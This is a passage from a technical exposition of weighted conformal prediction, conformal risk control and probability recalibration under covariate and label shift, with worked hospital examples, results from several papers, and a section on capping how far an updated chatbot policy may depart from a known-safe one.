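4. Take as the threshold the smallest score at which the accumulated probability reaches $1-\alpha$. If the finite scores don't add up to that much, the threshold is infinite.
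5. List every diagnosis whose score is at or below the threshold.

The infinite score takes the place of the new patient's score, which is unknown. If all the weights are equal, the rule is ordinary split conformal prediction. Otherwise, the threshold varies from patient to patient because it depends on $w(x)$.

The method repairs the step that fails under shift, in which the new patient was equally likely to be any member of the group. Suppose someone sees all $n+1$ patients, $z_1,\dots,z_{n+1}$, without knowing which one is new. The probability that it is patient $i$ is proportional to

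$$q(z_i)\prod_{j\ne i}p(z_j) = w(x_i)\prod_{j}p(z_j).$$

The product on the right is the same for every $i$, so the chances are proportional to the weights. The new patient's true score is therefore a draw from the group's scores with these chances, and it exceeds their weighted $1-\alpha$ quantile with probability at most $\alpha$. Replacing the unknown score with infinity cannot lower the threshold, so the bound still holds.

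The result is an expected-risk guarantee for missed labels, with target coverage of at least $1-\alpha$ averaged over source calibration sets and target patients. It requires knowing the ratio exactly, up to a constant factor that cancels in steps 2 and 3. The ratio can be unbounded. The theorem involves no comparison with the base predictor.

A patient who is very unusual for the source gets an infinite threshold, so the prediction is a list of every possible diagnosis. At $\alpha = 0.1$ this happens when $w(x)$ exceeds one ninth of the sum of the calibration weights, or about 111 with 1,000 calibration patients and weights that average 1. Such a list is useless, but it is valid and counts as a success in the average coverage.

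The extension to other losses changes conformal risk control in the same way. Zecchin, Hellström and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization and Informativeness of Weighted Conformal Risk Control Under Covariate Shift*, state the rule for losses between 0 and $B$ that never rise as the set grows and that vanish when the set contains every label. It picks the smallest $\lambda$ for which

$$\frac{\sum_{i} w(X_i)\,L_i(\lambda) + w(x)\,B}{\sum_{i} w(X_i) + w(x)} \le \alpha .$$

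The earlier proof carries over once weighted averages replace plain ones, and the expected loss on a target patient is at most $\alpha$.

Zecchin and colleagues tested a version of the rule that draws the model's parameters at random instead of using a fixed model. The task was to locate radio transmitters from their signal strengths at 137 base stations between Antwerp and Ghent. Each output was a circle, and the loss was the distance from the circle to the true position. A fixed group of stations was off half of the time during training and up to 90% of the time in use. As the shift grew, the circles stayed about the same size with 500 calibration examples but became much larger with 100. The paper's theoretical bound on set size suggests moving data from training to calibration when the shift is severe.

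### The price of shift

The expected-risk guarantee holds however large the shift is. A large shift instead makes the result depend more on the particular calibration set, and it produces more useless lists. The usual measure of this cost is the chi-square divergence,

$$\chi^2(Q\,\|\,P) = \mathbb{E}_P[w(X)^2] - 1,$$

which is the variance of the weights across source patients. It is 0 without a shift and 0.36 in the example with easy and hard patients.

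For bounded ratios, Pournaderi proves that the coverage achieved with one calibration set of size $n$ is, with high probability, within an error of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+\chi^2}{n}}$$

of the target level, up to a logarithmic factor. Without a shift the order is $\sqrt{1/n}$, so $n$ source examples are worth about $n/(1+\chi^2)$ target examples. The rate is more useful than the constants. For 1,000 examples, no shift and 90% confidence, the bound allows an error of about 34 percentage points, while the actual standard deviation is 0.9 points.

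No other way of choosing the threshold can improve on this rate for every problem. Isaev, Conrad and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression and Minimax Limits of Fixed-Score Calibration*, prove matching upper and lower bounds for a constructed case in which all target patients are of a single type. If that type makes up 5% of the source, its ratio is 20, everyone else's is 0, and $1+\chi^2 = 20$. Of 1,000 calibration patients, about 50 are of that type, and the other 950 may carry no information about outcomes in the target. The weighted rule is then split conformal prediction on those 50, and its coverage has a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points when the intended coverage is 90%.

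The lower bound applies to the hardest problems, with the score and the ratio fixed in advance. A particular score can do better, and Pournaderi cites sharper bounds in which the relevant variance is sometimes much smaller than $1+\chi^2$.

For a measurement that follows a standard normal distribution at the source and has its mean shifted by $\mu$ at the target, the ratio is $w(x) = e^{\mu x - \mu^2/2}$, and

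$$1+\chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{2\mu X-\mu^2}\big] = e^{2\mu^2-\mu^2} = e^{\mu^2}.$$

| Mean shift, in standard deviations | $1+\chi^2$ | What 1,000 calibration examples are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 368 |
| 2 | 54.6 | 18 |
| 2.5 | 518 | 2 |

These values are a rule of thumb, because the theorem for bounded ratios doesn't apply to the normal ratio, which has no upper limit. Pournaderi also proves a bound for normal shifts with capped weights, but with 500 examples this bound allows errors of more than 60 percentage points in every case he evaluates.

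Small shifts in many inputs can greatly reduce the effective sample size, because the factors $1+\chi^2$ multiply when the inputs are independent. If ten independent measurements each move by half a standard deviation, the product is $e^{2.5} \approx 12$, and 1,000 examples have an effective sample size of 82. With forty such measurements, the product is about 22,000, and the effective sample size of 1,000 examples falls below one.

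### Compressing the inputs

Much of this loss may be avoidable. Suppose that one measurement predicts the outcome and that only a second measurement, independent of the first and unrelated to the outcome, has shifted. The full ratio varies with the second measurement, although calibration on the first alone would need no weights. Pournaderi proposes replacing the input $X$ with a summary $Z = T(X)$ and weighting by the ratio of the summary's distributions, $w_Z = q(z)/p(z)$. This ratio is the average of the full ratio over source patients with the same summary. Averaging can't increase the variance, so $\chi^2$ is never larger than with the full ratio.

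In the main simulation there were 40 inputs, 500 calibration examples and a mean shift of 2.5 standard deviations. The outcome's mean and its noise both depended on a single linear combination of the inputs, and the summary was an estimate of that combination. Pournaderi ran each rule 200 times at a 90% target:

| Rule | Average coverage | Infinite sets | Runs with coverage below 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
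| No weights | 64.1% | 0% | 100% |
| Full weights | 93.1% | 37.8% | 6% |
| Full weights, capped at 20 | 89.2% | 0% | 21% |
| Weights from the summary | 92.3% | 8.0% | 7% |

Full weighting gives many infinite sets because patients' weights can be large. If the 500 calibration weights add up to 500, any patient with a weight above 56 gets an infinite set. A patient at the target's mean has a weight of 23, and one a standard deviation further out has a weight of 277.

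Compressing the inputs can also create a shift that no weighting can correct. Suppose two types of patient have the same summary, and their outcomes are normal with standard deviation 1 and means 0 and 3. The source has equal numbers of both types, but the target has only the type with mean 0. After compression, the source and target inputs look identical, so every weight is 1. But the outcome distribution for that summary differs between source and target by a total variation distance of 0.43, so the covariate shift has become a conditional shift.

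Pournaderi calls the average of this distance over target patients the leakage, $\Delta$, and proves that coverage is at least $1-\alpha-\Delta$. The leakage is zero if the summary keeps everything that predicts the outcome or everything that determines the ratio. Otherwise, the leakage depends on whether the discarded part of the shift is related to the discarded part of the signal.

He also shows that even unlimited calibration data can't remove it. For small $\Delta$, he constructs problems in which every way of choosing a threshold from compressed data has a worst-case coverage error of at least $\alpha\Delta/(\alpha+\Delta)$. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\Delta = 0.02$, this lower bound is 1.7 percentage points.

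A poor summary can also make predictions worse. In another simulation, a random eight-number summary kept coverage at 90% but tripled the length of the intervals, because the predictor lost most of its information. Giving the predictor all 40 inputs and using the summary only for the weights solved this problem. The leakage then concerns the distribution of the score given the summary, so the summary has to capture where the predictor's errors are large.

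Such a summary is harder to find outside a simulation designed to have one. On California house prices, with a shift created by resampling, prediction sets built with full weights covered 92% to 93% of cases, but were infinite for 7% to 13%. Sets built with summaries learned from the data covered about 88% to 89%, and fell 3 to 7 points short of the 90% target under a stronger shift. The weights in this experiment were smoothed estimates, so the effects of leakage and estimation error can't be separated.

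Choosing among the rules with 100 labelled target examples brought coverage to about 89%. But Pournaderi notes that a hospital with those labels could also calibrate on them directly, with a guaranteed error of the same order.

### Estimated weights

Everything so far assumes that the ratio is known, but a hospital almost never knows it. A common way to estimate it is to train a classifier to distinguish source records from target records. The classifier's odds that a record came from the target are proportional to the ratio, and weighted conformal prediction needs the ratio only up to a constant factor.

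Suppose the estimate $\hat w$ comes from separate data, and rescale it to average 1 over the source. The coverage guarantee then becomes

$$\Pr(Y \in C(X)) \ge 1-\alpha-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_P\big|\hat w(X)-w(X)\big| .$$

The last term is the total variation distance between the target input distribution and the one that the estimated weights represent. In Pournaderi's simulation, with 2,000 unlabelled examples from each population, it averaged 0.149 for the full 40 inputs and 0.017 for the one-number summary. Coverage hardly changed in either case, but the test was favourable because the classifier had the right mathematical form for this shift.

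Capping the weights at $M$ deliberately introduces the same kind of error and lowers coverage by at most $\mathbb{E}_P[\max(w-M,0)]$. For the cap of 20 in the table, this bound guarantees only 52% coverage, although the measured average was 89%.

Bounds like these are pessimistic because wrong weights matter only where they change the average loss. If the error rate is the same for every kind of patient, any weights give the right answer. Lou and Luo (2026), in *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction*, turn this into a finite-sample result for bounded losses that never rise with the threshold. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over calibration sets, the risk of their chosen threshold satisfies

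$$R_Q(\hat\lambda) \le \alpha + B\,\big(\Delta_w\Delta_s + \Delta_{\text{shift}} + \eta_n\big).$$

Here $\Delta_w = \mathbb{E}_P|\hat w - w|$ is the error in the weights, and $\Delta_s$ is half the largest difference in expected loss between two inputs at the same threshold, divided by $B$. The term $\Delta_{\text{shift}}$ allows for a change in the distribution of labels given inputs, and $\eta_n$ shrinks as the calibration set grows. The estimated weights must be bounded and come from data outside the calibration set.

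The product is exact in the example of the easy and hard patients. Using no weights means $\hat w = 1$, so $\Delta_w = 0.6$. At the chosen threshold the expected losses are 0.04 and 0.16, and half the difference is 0.06. The product is 0.036, which is the amount by which the 13.6% risk exceeds the 10% target. The general coverage bound, which ignores the losses, allows an excess of up to 0.3.

This means a hospital is safe under pure covariate shift if either the weights are accurate or the score makes the loss about equally likely for every kind of patient. Statisticians call estimates with this property doubly robust. Yang, Kuchibhotla and Tchetgen Tchetgen had already developed doubly robust conformal methods, but their validity is asymptotic, meaning it holds in the limit of large samples. Lou and Luo's inequality holds at any sample size, but a hospital can't compute all of it. The hospital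 can get some idea of $\Delta_s$ from calibration data, but it doesn't know the true $\Delta_w$, and unlabelled records contain no information about $\Delta_{\text{shift}}$.

In their experiments, a rule that ignored the shift exceeded its risk limit more often as the calibration set grew.

### Bounding the risk of the chosen threshold

Weighted conformal prediction controls the error rate only on average over calibration sets, and the chi-square penalty implies that the error rate for a single set can be far from that average. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2021) obtains a high-probability guarantee by rejection sampling. If no weight exceeds $b$, the method keeps each calibration example with probability $w(X_i)/b$. The remaining examples are independent draws from the target distribution, so the exact binomial rule for unshifted data applies to them.

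On average, $n/b$ examples remain. With easy and hard patients, $b = 1.6$, so 625 of 1,000 remain. If one rare kind of patient has a weight of 50, only about 20 remain. That is too few to certify a 10% error rate with 90% confidence, even if the rule makes no errors on them, because a rule that errs 10% of the time has a 12% chance of making no errors on 20 examples ($0.9^{20} = 0.12$).

When the weights are estimated, Park and colleagues use an interval around each one. They take the upper end for examples that the prediction set misses and the lower end for examples that it covers, which is the worst case for the error rate. The guarantee then fails with probability at most $\delta_C + \delta_w$, where $\delta_C$ is the allowance for the calibration sample and $\delta_w$ is the allowance for the intervals. Constructing the intervals requires a smoothness assumption about the two distributions,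 and Almeida and colleagues object that users have no guidance on how to set its constant.

Almeida and colleagues keep all the examples instead. By the change-of-measure identity, a threshold's target risk equals its average weighted loss under the source distribution, so they can test the hypothesis that the risk exceeds $\alpha$ by running Learn then Test on the weighted losses. As before, the loss doesn't have to fall as the threshold rises. The theorem assumes accurate weights and a known upper limit $b$.

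A weighted error can take any value up to $b$, not just 0 or 1, so the exact binomial calculation no longer works. A p-value based on betting replaces it. An imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets, example by example, that the loss will be below $\alpha$. If the true risk exceeds $\alpha$, the bets are unfavourable, and the chance of ever reaching $1/\delta$ units is at most $\delta$. A threshold passes if the gambler reaches $1/\delta$ units.

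Some risks concern only part of the population. The false positive rate, for example, is the share of healthy patients that a rule flags. Simple weighting doesn't work for these risks, because a covariate shift can change which inputs are typical of healthy patients. Almeida and colleagues assign every patient outside the relevant group a loss of exactly $\alpha$. The average over everyone then exceeds $\alpha$ if and only if the average within the group does, so the identity applies again.

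The test used synthetic bank-account data, divided by credit risk and constructed so that only the inputs shifted. The false positive rate had to be at most 5%, with 95% confidence. For the high-risk group, calibrating without weights produced about twice the intended rate. Weighting and rejection sampling both met the limit almost everywhere, but in the medium-risk group they exceeded it by about 0.25 percentage points, probably because of errors in the weights. On average, weighting let less fraud through than rejection sampling did.

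Almeida and colleagues had less success with images. They calibrated on pictures in six styles and then used the classifier on one style at a time, with a 10% limit on missed labels. The limit held only for photographs and quick drawings, which indicates that the relationship between inputs and labels had changed in the other four styles. For those four, weighting brought the error closer to 10% than no correction did. It also gave shorter lists of labels than rejection sampling, but they warn that a less conservative method can make violations worse when its assumption is false.

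Park and colleagues used the same image collection in 2021, and the error of their interval method stayed below 10% for every style, averaging about 6% to 8%. Their method was far more conservative, with $\delta = 10^{-5}$ and an allowance for errors in the weights, and this extra margin may have compensated for some of the conditional shift. For infographics, the hardest style, the average list contained 216 of the 345 possible labels.

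None of these papers proves that the corrected predictor beats the base predictor. Learn then Test could show that the corrected predictor does no worse if applied to the difference between the two predictors' losses, as in the unshifted case but with weights. This result would hold only if the weights were correct and only the inputs had shifted.

### Shifts that a system causes by its own actions

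The ratio doesn't always have to be estimated from data. When a company updates a chatbot, the questions may stay the same while the answers change. The company can then compute the ratio, because it knows how likely the old and new versions are to give each answer. In the identity, the input becomes the question together with the answer, and the loss indicates whether the answer did harm.

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, use this to decide how far a system may depart from behaviour already known to be safe. A policy $\pi(a\mid x)$ gives the probability of action $a$ in context $x$. They start from a safe policy $\pi_0$, whose risk is at most $\alpha$, and a new policy $\pi_t$ optimised for performance. They then mix the two by capping the ratio at $\beta$:

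$$\pi_t^{(\beta)}(a\mid x) \propto \min\big(\pi_t(a\mid x),\ \beta\,\pi_0(a\mid x)\big).$$

Suppose the safe policy gives cautious answers 90% of the time and bold ones 10%, while the new policy gives cautious answers 20% of the time and bold ones 80%. If 5% of cautious answers and 30% of bold ones are harmful, the safe policy has a risk of 7.5% and the new policy has a risk of 25%. With $\beta = 0.5$, the capped values are 0.20 for cautious answers and 0.05 for bold ones. After rescaling, the mixed policy gives bold answers 20% of the time and has a risk of 10%.

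The harm rates are unknown in practice, so the method estimates each candidate's risk from the safe policy's record, with weights and a worst-case loss for the next action. It starts at the smallest $\beta$ and raises it until the estimate first exceeds $\alpha$. The loss of a given action doesn't depend on $\beta$, and the risk of the mixed policy needn't rise steadily with it, so the monotone proof isn't available. With exact weights and losses in $[0,B]$, Prinster and colleagues prove instead that the expected loss is at most

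$$\alpha + \max(\alpha, B-\alpha)\,\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ bounds the average relative change in the chosen $\beta$ when one observation replaces another. With $\alpha = 0.1$, $B = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.02$, the bound is 11.8%. It is an average over past data as well as over the next context and action, and it promises nothing about performance relative to the safe policy.

After the first round, the observations aren't independent, because each new policy depends on data that earlier policies collected. The exact weights therefore require a sum over every order in which the observations could have arrived, and ten observations have about 3.6 million orders. Prinster and colleagues approximate the past policies by a single mixture, but the theorem doesn't cover this approximation.

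They tried the approximation on a benchmark that imitates the design of biological sequences, where an action is harmful if the sequence is infeasible. The infeasible share of proposed sequences soon exceeded 80% without control, but followed the chosen limit with control. Moderate limits, above 60%, led to slightly better sequences than no limit, probably because the system wasted fewer trials.

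Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, aim to bound the risk of the policy chosen in each round. They estimate the risk of every policy in a finite set and add a margin large enough to cover the worst underestimate in the set with probability $1-\delta$. A policy is acceptable if its estimate plus the margin is at most $\alpha$, and a known safe policy is the fallback. If the margin were exact, the chance of accepting even one policy with a risk above $\alpha$ would be at most $\delta$.

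The exact margin is unknown, so they estimate it with a bootstrap, which measures how much the risk estimates change under random perturbations of the data. This makes the guarantee asymptotic. The chance of exceeding $\alpha$ is at most $\delta$ in the limit of many rounds, but it may be higher in the early ones. They also replace the sum over orders with a faster approximation, which takes a table of the probabilities that each policy gives to each past action and rescales the rows and columns until each sums to 1. In their tests, which included safe question answering and the filtering of medical claims, the risk stayed within the limit.

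Both methods assume that the distribution of contexts stays the same. If a medical chatbot's bolder answers change which patients consult it, the ratio of answer probabilities accounts for only part of the shift. The company would then have to estimate the rest from data, as the hospital does.

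## Recalibrating probabilities when class frequencies shift

If a disease is rarer at the target hospital than at the source but produces the same ECGs, the likelihood ratio takes only two values, one for diseased patients and one for healthy ones. These are much easier to estimate than the function of the patient's record that weighting by inputs requires. A hospital can use them to correct the predicted probabilities as well as a threshold. But the correction assumes that the probabilities were accurate at the source, so recalibration has to start there.

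### What recalibration can gain and lose

The mean squared error of a probability forecast, as noted earlier, is the label variance minus sharpness plus calibration error. At the invented source hospital half of the patients are diseased, so the label variance is 0.25. Of the high scorers 80% are diseased, and of the low scorers 20%. Here are three possible forecasts:

| Forecast for high and low scorers | Sharpness | Calibration error | Mean squared error |
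|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 80% and 20% | 0.09 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 95% and 5% | 0.09 | 0.0225 | 0.1825 |

The forecast of 95% and 5% is overconfident, but its error is much lower than that of the perfectly calibrated constant forecast, which doesn't help a doctor decide which patients to examine first.

A recalibration map $h$ receives only the score $f(x)$, so the best it can do is to output the true frequency of disease at that score, $h^*(z) = P(Y=1\mid f(X)=z)$. Sun and colleagues judge every other map by its mean squared distance from $h^*$, which they call the recalibration risk. Writing $Z = f(X)$, they split it into two parts:

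$$R(h) = \mathbb{E}\big[(h(Z)-h^*(Z))^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(h(Z)-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid h(Z)])^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid h(Z)]-h^*(Z))^2\big].$$

The first part is the calibration error of the corrected forecast. The second is the sharpness lost when $h$ gives the same output to patients with different risks. The cross term is zero because, among patients with the same corrected forecast, the average of $h^*(Z)$ is $\mathbb{E}[Y\mid h(Z)]$.

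The mean squared error of the corrected forecast is $R(h)$ plus a constant that no map can reduce. The base predictor's error is the same constant plus its calibration error. An upper bound on $R(h)$ therefore guarantees that the corrected forecast has a lower mean squared error than the base predictor whenever the bound is smaller than the base predictor's calibration error.

### Choosing the number of bins

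Equal-mass binning sorts the $n$ calibration examples by score and divides them into $B$ groups of equal size. The corrected forecast for a new patient is the share of diseased patients in the group whose score range contains that patient's score.

With more bins, each average uses fewer labels and is noisier. With fewer bins, patients with different risks get the same forecast. Sun and colleagues bound both effects. If $B$ divides $n$, then for all but a share $\delta$ of calibration sets

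$$R(\hat h) \le \left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4B/\delta)}{2(n/B-1)}}+\frac{B}{n}\right)^2 + \frac{8K^2}{B^2}.$$

The squared bracket bounds the calibration error. Each bin has $n/B$ labels, so its average is off by roughly $\sqrt{B/n}$, and the square is of order $B/n$. The last term bounds the lost sharpness, provided that the true risk never falls as the score rises, and that between any two scores it rises by at most $K$ times the share of patients who score between them. A bin holding about $1/B$ of the patients then spans risks that differ by about $K/B$. The factor of 8 allows for bins that hold up to twice their intended share.

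Setting $B/n$ equal to $1/B^2$ gives $B = n^{1/3}$ and a recalibration risk of order $n^{-2/3}$, ignoring logarithms. To see the balance in numbers, suppose the true risks are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and there are 1,000 calibration examples. The typical errors are then approximately:

| Bins | Calibration error | Lost sharpness | Recalibration risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0009 | 0.0033 | 0.0042 |
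| 10 | 0.0017 | 0.0008 | 0.0025 |
| 20 | 0.0033 | 0.0002 | 0.0035 |
| 50 | 0.0083 | 0.00003 | 0.0084 |

The guaranteed values are far larger. For ten bins with $K = 1$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the formula gives 0.11. The theorem also requires a minimum number of calibration examples, which is about 128,000 for ten bins with the constant that Sun and colleagues suggest. In their simulations, though, the best number of bins grew like $n^{1/3}$, and the risk changed little near the optimum, so a hospital doesn't need to find the exact number.

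Fitting a curve with a few parameters can do better. Sun and colleagues derive a rate of about $1/n$ for a method that fits such a curve before binning, provided that the true map $h^*$ belongs to the chosen family. If it doesn't, some error remains however many labels there are. (Online Platt scaling keeps refitting a curve of this kind as labels arrive.)

### The Bayes correction

Let $p_1$ and $q_1$ be the frequencies of disease at the source and the target, and $p_0$ and $q_0$ those of health. By Bayes' rule, the odds of disease for a patient with record $x$ at the target are

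$$\frac{Q(Y=1\mid x)}{Q(Y=0\mid x)} = \frac{q_1\,q(x\mid 1)}{q_0\,q(x\mid 0)} = \frac{q_1\,p(x\mid 1)}{q_0\,p(x\mid 0)} = \frac{q_1/p_1}{q_0/p_0}\cdot\frac{P(Y=1\mid x)}{P(Y=0\mid x)} .$$

The second equality is the label-shift assumption. The correction multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor. With the class weights $w_1 = q_1/p_1$ and $w_0 = q_0/p_0$, a source probability $z$ becomes

$$g(z) = \frac{w_1 z}{w_1 z + w_0(1-z)} .$$

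Suppose the share of patients with the disease falls from 50% to 10%, so that $w_1 = 0.2$ and $w_0 = 1.8$. A source probability of 0.8 becomes $0.16/(0.16+0.36) \approx 0.31$. This correction multiplies the odds by 1/9, from 4:1 to 4:9, and so adds a constant to the log-odds, as did the label-free shift that improved the ECG probabilities in Boston.

The derivation also holds if a score replaces the full record, so the best recalibration map at the target is $g$ applied to the best map at the source. But $g$ can amplify errors in its input. If the true source probability is 0.8 and an overconfident model outputs 0.95, the corrected value is 0.68 instead of 0.31, so the error grows from 0.15 to 0.37. $g$ is steepest at one end of the scale, where its slope equals the larger weight divided by the smaller, which is 9 here.

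The correction can be wrong even when the new class frequency is exactly right. Tasche (2025), in *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers*, studies banks that have an estimate of next year's default rate but don't know which borrowers will default. Many recalibration maps make the average predicted probability match the estimate. The Bayes formula is one of them, and it is the right one under label shift.

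In the covariate-shift hospital from the first example, the Bayes correction makes correct probabilities wrong. There, 39.2% of patients are diseased, 32% score high, and the source probabilities of 80% for high scorers and 20% for the rest are still correct. Correcting for a change in disease frequency from 50% to 39.2% lowers them to 72% and 14%. A hospital that knows the true frequency can notice the mistake, because the corrected probabilities average 32.5% instead of 39.2%.

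Tasche points out another check for label shift, which leaves the distribution of scores within each class unchanged. The chance that a random positive case outscores a random negative one must therefore stay the same, so a change rules out label shift. Measuring this chance directly requires some labelled target cases, and an unchanged value doesn't prove label shift.

### Combining source and target labels

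A hospital with many source labels and a few of its own can use the first to recalibrate and the second to count how common the disease is. Sun and colleagues fit an equal-mass binning map $\hat h_P$ to $n_P$ source labels, estimate the class weights from the class counts in both samples, and apply the Bayes correction $\hat g$ with the estimated weights. The recalibration risk at the target satisfies

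$$R_Q(\hat g\circ\hat h_P) \le 2F + \frac{2\,w_{\max}^3}{w_{\min}^2}\,R_P(\hat h_P), \qquad F = \left(\frac{\rho_1-\rho_0}{\rho_1+\rho_0}\right)^2,$$

where $\rho_k = \hat w_k/w_k$ is the estimated weight of class $k$ divided by the true one. The term $F$ is the error from the class frequencies. It is zero if both estimated weights are exact, or too large by the same factor, since a common factor cancels in $g$. Suppose the true frequency is 10% and 13 of 100 target patients have the disease, which is one standard deviation too many. With an exact source frequency, $\rho_1 = 1.3$ and $\rho_0 = 0.97$, and $F$ is 0.022. A source probability of 0.8 then becomes 0.37 instead of 0.31.

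The other term is the source recalibration risk, multiplied by factors that account for the shift to the target. The steepest slope of $g$ contributes $w_{\max}/w_{\min}$, which is squared because the loss is squared. A further factor of $w_{\max}$ is included because the patients with the worst errors may be more common at the target. The factor of 2 in both terms comes from the inequality $(a+b)^2 \le 2a^2+2b^2$, which separates the two sources of error.

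When the frequency of the positive class falls from 50% to 10%, the multiplier on the source risk is $2\times 1.8^3/0.2^2 \approx 292$. Even the best value in the binning table, 0.0025, then gives a bound of 0.73, whereas forecasting 10% for everyone has a mean squared error of 0.09. The high-probability version of the theorem, with $\delta = 0.1$, requires at least 1,370 target labels, and about 274,000 are needed to bring its class-frequency term below 0.01.

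With about $n_P^{1/3}$ bins and no more target labels than source labels, the risk is of order $n_P^{-2/3} + n_Q^{-1}$, where $n_Q$ is the number of target labels. If source labels are plentiful, reaching a risk of $\varepsilon$ requires about $1/\varepsilon$ target labels, compared with $\varepsilon^{-3/2}$ for binning on target labels alone. Ignoring constants, that is 100 labels instead of 1,000 for $\varepsilon = 0.01$. Fewer are needed because the target labels are used to estimate only one frequency rather than a whole curve.

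Sun and colleagues tested the method on a simulated measurement, normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 2 for positive cases and −2 for negative ones. The base predictor was badly underconfident. Positives made up 50% of cases at the source and 10% at the target, and the method used 1,000 source labels and 100 target labels. The table gives averages over ten runs, except for the uncorrected predictor, whose error follows from the set-up.

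| Correction | Calibration error | Lost sharpness | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.030 | 0 | about 0.040 |
| Binning on source labels only | 0.016 | 0.0032 | 0.029 |
| Binning on target labels only | 0.0020 | 0.049 | 0.060 |
| Bayes correction without binning | 0.026 | 0 | 0.035 |
| Binning on source labels, then Bayes correction | 0.00019 | 0.0032 | 0.0127 |

Recalibrating on the 100 target labels alone made the forecasts worse than leaving the model unchanged. With so few labels, the rule uses only four or five bins, which reduces the calibration error but discards most of the information in the scores. The combined method came close to the lowest error that any recalibration map could achieve, about 0.009. The finite-sample theorem doesn't cover this result with 100 target labels, and the simulated shift was exactly a label shift.

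For more than two classes there is a bound on calibration alone. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, consider the class probabilities in each bin and add up the absolute errors over the classes. At the target, this sum is at most

$$2\,\frac{w_{\max}}{w_{\min}}\times(\text{the same sum at the source}) + \frac{2\max_k|\hat w_k-w_k|}{w_{\min}},$$

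where $w_{\min}$ is the smallest nonzero weight. The bound applies to any fixed set of bins, but it doesn't limit the sharpness lost by using them.

### Estimating class frequencies without target labels

Under label shift, a hospital can estimate its class frequencies from unlabelled records. In the invented example, 80% of diseased patients and 20% of healthy ones score high at the source, and label shift keeps these rates the same. If 32% of the target's patients score high, the frequency of disease $q_1$ must satisfy

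$$0.8\,q_1 + 0.2\,(1-q_1) = 0.32,$$

so it is 20%. With more classes this becomes a system of linear equations. The coefficients form the confusion matrix, which records how often the model predicts each class for patients of each true class. Lipton, Wang and Smola introduced this version, Black Box Shift Estimation, in 2018. The model doesn't have to be accurate or calibrated, because the source labels measure its error rates.

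A weak model makes the estimate imprecise. With 1,000 unlabelled records, the sampling error in the share of high scorers is about 1.5 percentage points. Dividing this by the difference between the rates of high scores among people with and without the disease, $0.8 - 0.2$, gives an error of about 2.5 points in the frequency of disease. With a weaker model whose rates were 55% and 45%, the error would be about 16 points.

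The alternative is maximum likelihood, which chooses the class weights that make the unlabelled target records most probable. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker gave a simple procedure for it in 2002:

1. Start with the source frequencies.
2. Apply the Bayes correction to every target record, using the current frequencies.
3. Average the corrected probabilities and take the result as the new frequencies.
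4. Repeat until the frequencies stop changing.

In the example, the estimated frequency of disease goes from 50% to 39.2%, then to 32.5% and 28.4%, and settles at 20%.

This method uses the model's stated probabilities, so it matters whether they are right. If the model states 95% and 5% where the truth at the source is 80% and 20%, the estimate settles at 30%, and more target records don't help. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, prove that maximum likelihood finds the true weights in the limit of many records if the predictor is calibrated and the classes are distinguishable. For a predictor that is only approximately calibrated, they bound the error of the estimated weights by a sum of the form

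$$\|\hat w - w\| \lesssim \frac{1}{\sigma}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt m} + \mathcal{E}(f)\right),$$

leaving out constants. Here $m$ is the number of unlabelled target records, $\mathcal{E}(f)$ is the root-mean-square calibration error at the source, and $\sigma$ is small when the predictor's outputs barely separate the classes. Only the first term shrinks as target records accumulate.

In the paper's experiments on simulated data and small images, maximum likelihood with a recalibrated predictor had a mean squared error 2 to 10 times lower than the confusion-matrix method. The advantage disappeared when maximum likelihood used only the predicted classes. The paper concludes that the confusion-matrix method is less accurate because it discards the predicted probabilities, not because it solves the equations less well.

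Podkopaev and Ramdas see a circularity here. The theory for maximum likelihood requires the whole vector of class probabilities to be calibrated, and with many classes, a calibration set of realistic size cannot guarantee this. The problem is smaller with two classes. Sun and colleagues sketch a proof that their two-stage method keeps its $1/n_Q$ rate when the $n_Q$ target records are unlabelled, provided there are enough source labels.

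Both methods fail if one class looks to the model like a mixture of others. Suppose the model's outputs for a third disease are distributed like an equal mixture of those for two common ones. Then 10% more patients with the third disease would produce the same distribution of outputs as 5% more with each of the others, so the two cases can't be distinguished using unlabelled records. Garg and colleagues show that the class frequencies are unique when the classes' output distributions are linearly independent, which rules out such mixtures.

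Both methods also fail without warning if the shift isn't a label shift. The covariate-shift hospital also has 32% high scorers, so they estimate that 20% of its patients are diseased, when 39.2% are. The Bayes correction then lowers the forecast for high scorers from a correct 80% to 50%.

Smaller violations do limited damage. Lecestre (2026), in *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification*, supposes that a share $\lambda$ of the target records come from some other distribution, such as patients with a disease that the source never had. If the predictor is otherwise exact, the maximum-likelihood estimate $\hat q$ of the frequencies of the $k$ known classes satisfies

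$$C\,\|\hat q - q\|_1^2 \le \lambda + \frac{k\ln(m/k)+\xi}{m}$$

with probability at least $1-e^{-\xi}$, whatever the foreign records look like. The constant $C$ depends on how well separated the classes are. With two classes, 1,000 records and 90% confidence, the sampling term is about 0.015, so contamination starts to dominate the bound at around 1.5% of the records.

The class weights also give an estimate of how miscalibrated a model is on the target data. In *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels*, Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues (2023) reweight the labelled source cases in each score bin and divide by the share of target records in that bin. In the label-shift example, diseased high scorers make up 40% of the source. Their weight is 0.4, so they should make up 16% of the target, where 32% of patients score high. The disease rate among high scorers is therefore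 50%, and the model's 80% is too high. The estimate relies on the same assumption as the correction, so it can't test that assumption.

### Prediction sets

Changing class frequencies can also lower the coverage of prediction sets. Suppose 10% of source patients have a disease, and the sets contain the true diagnosis for 95% of healthy patients but only 45% of diseased ones. Overall coverage is 90%, but it falls to 80% if the disease becomes three times as common.

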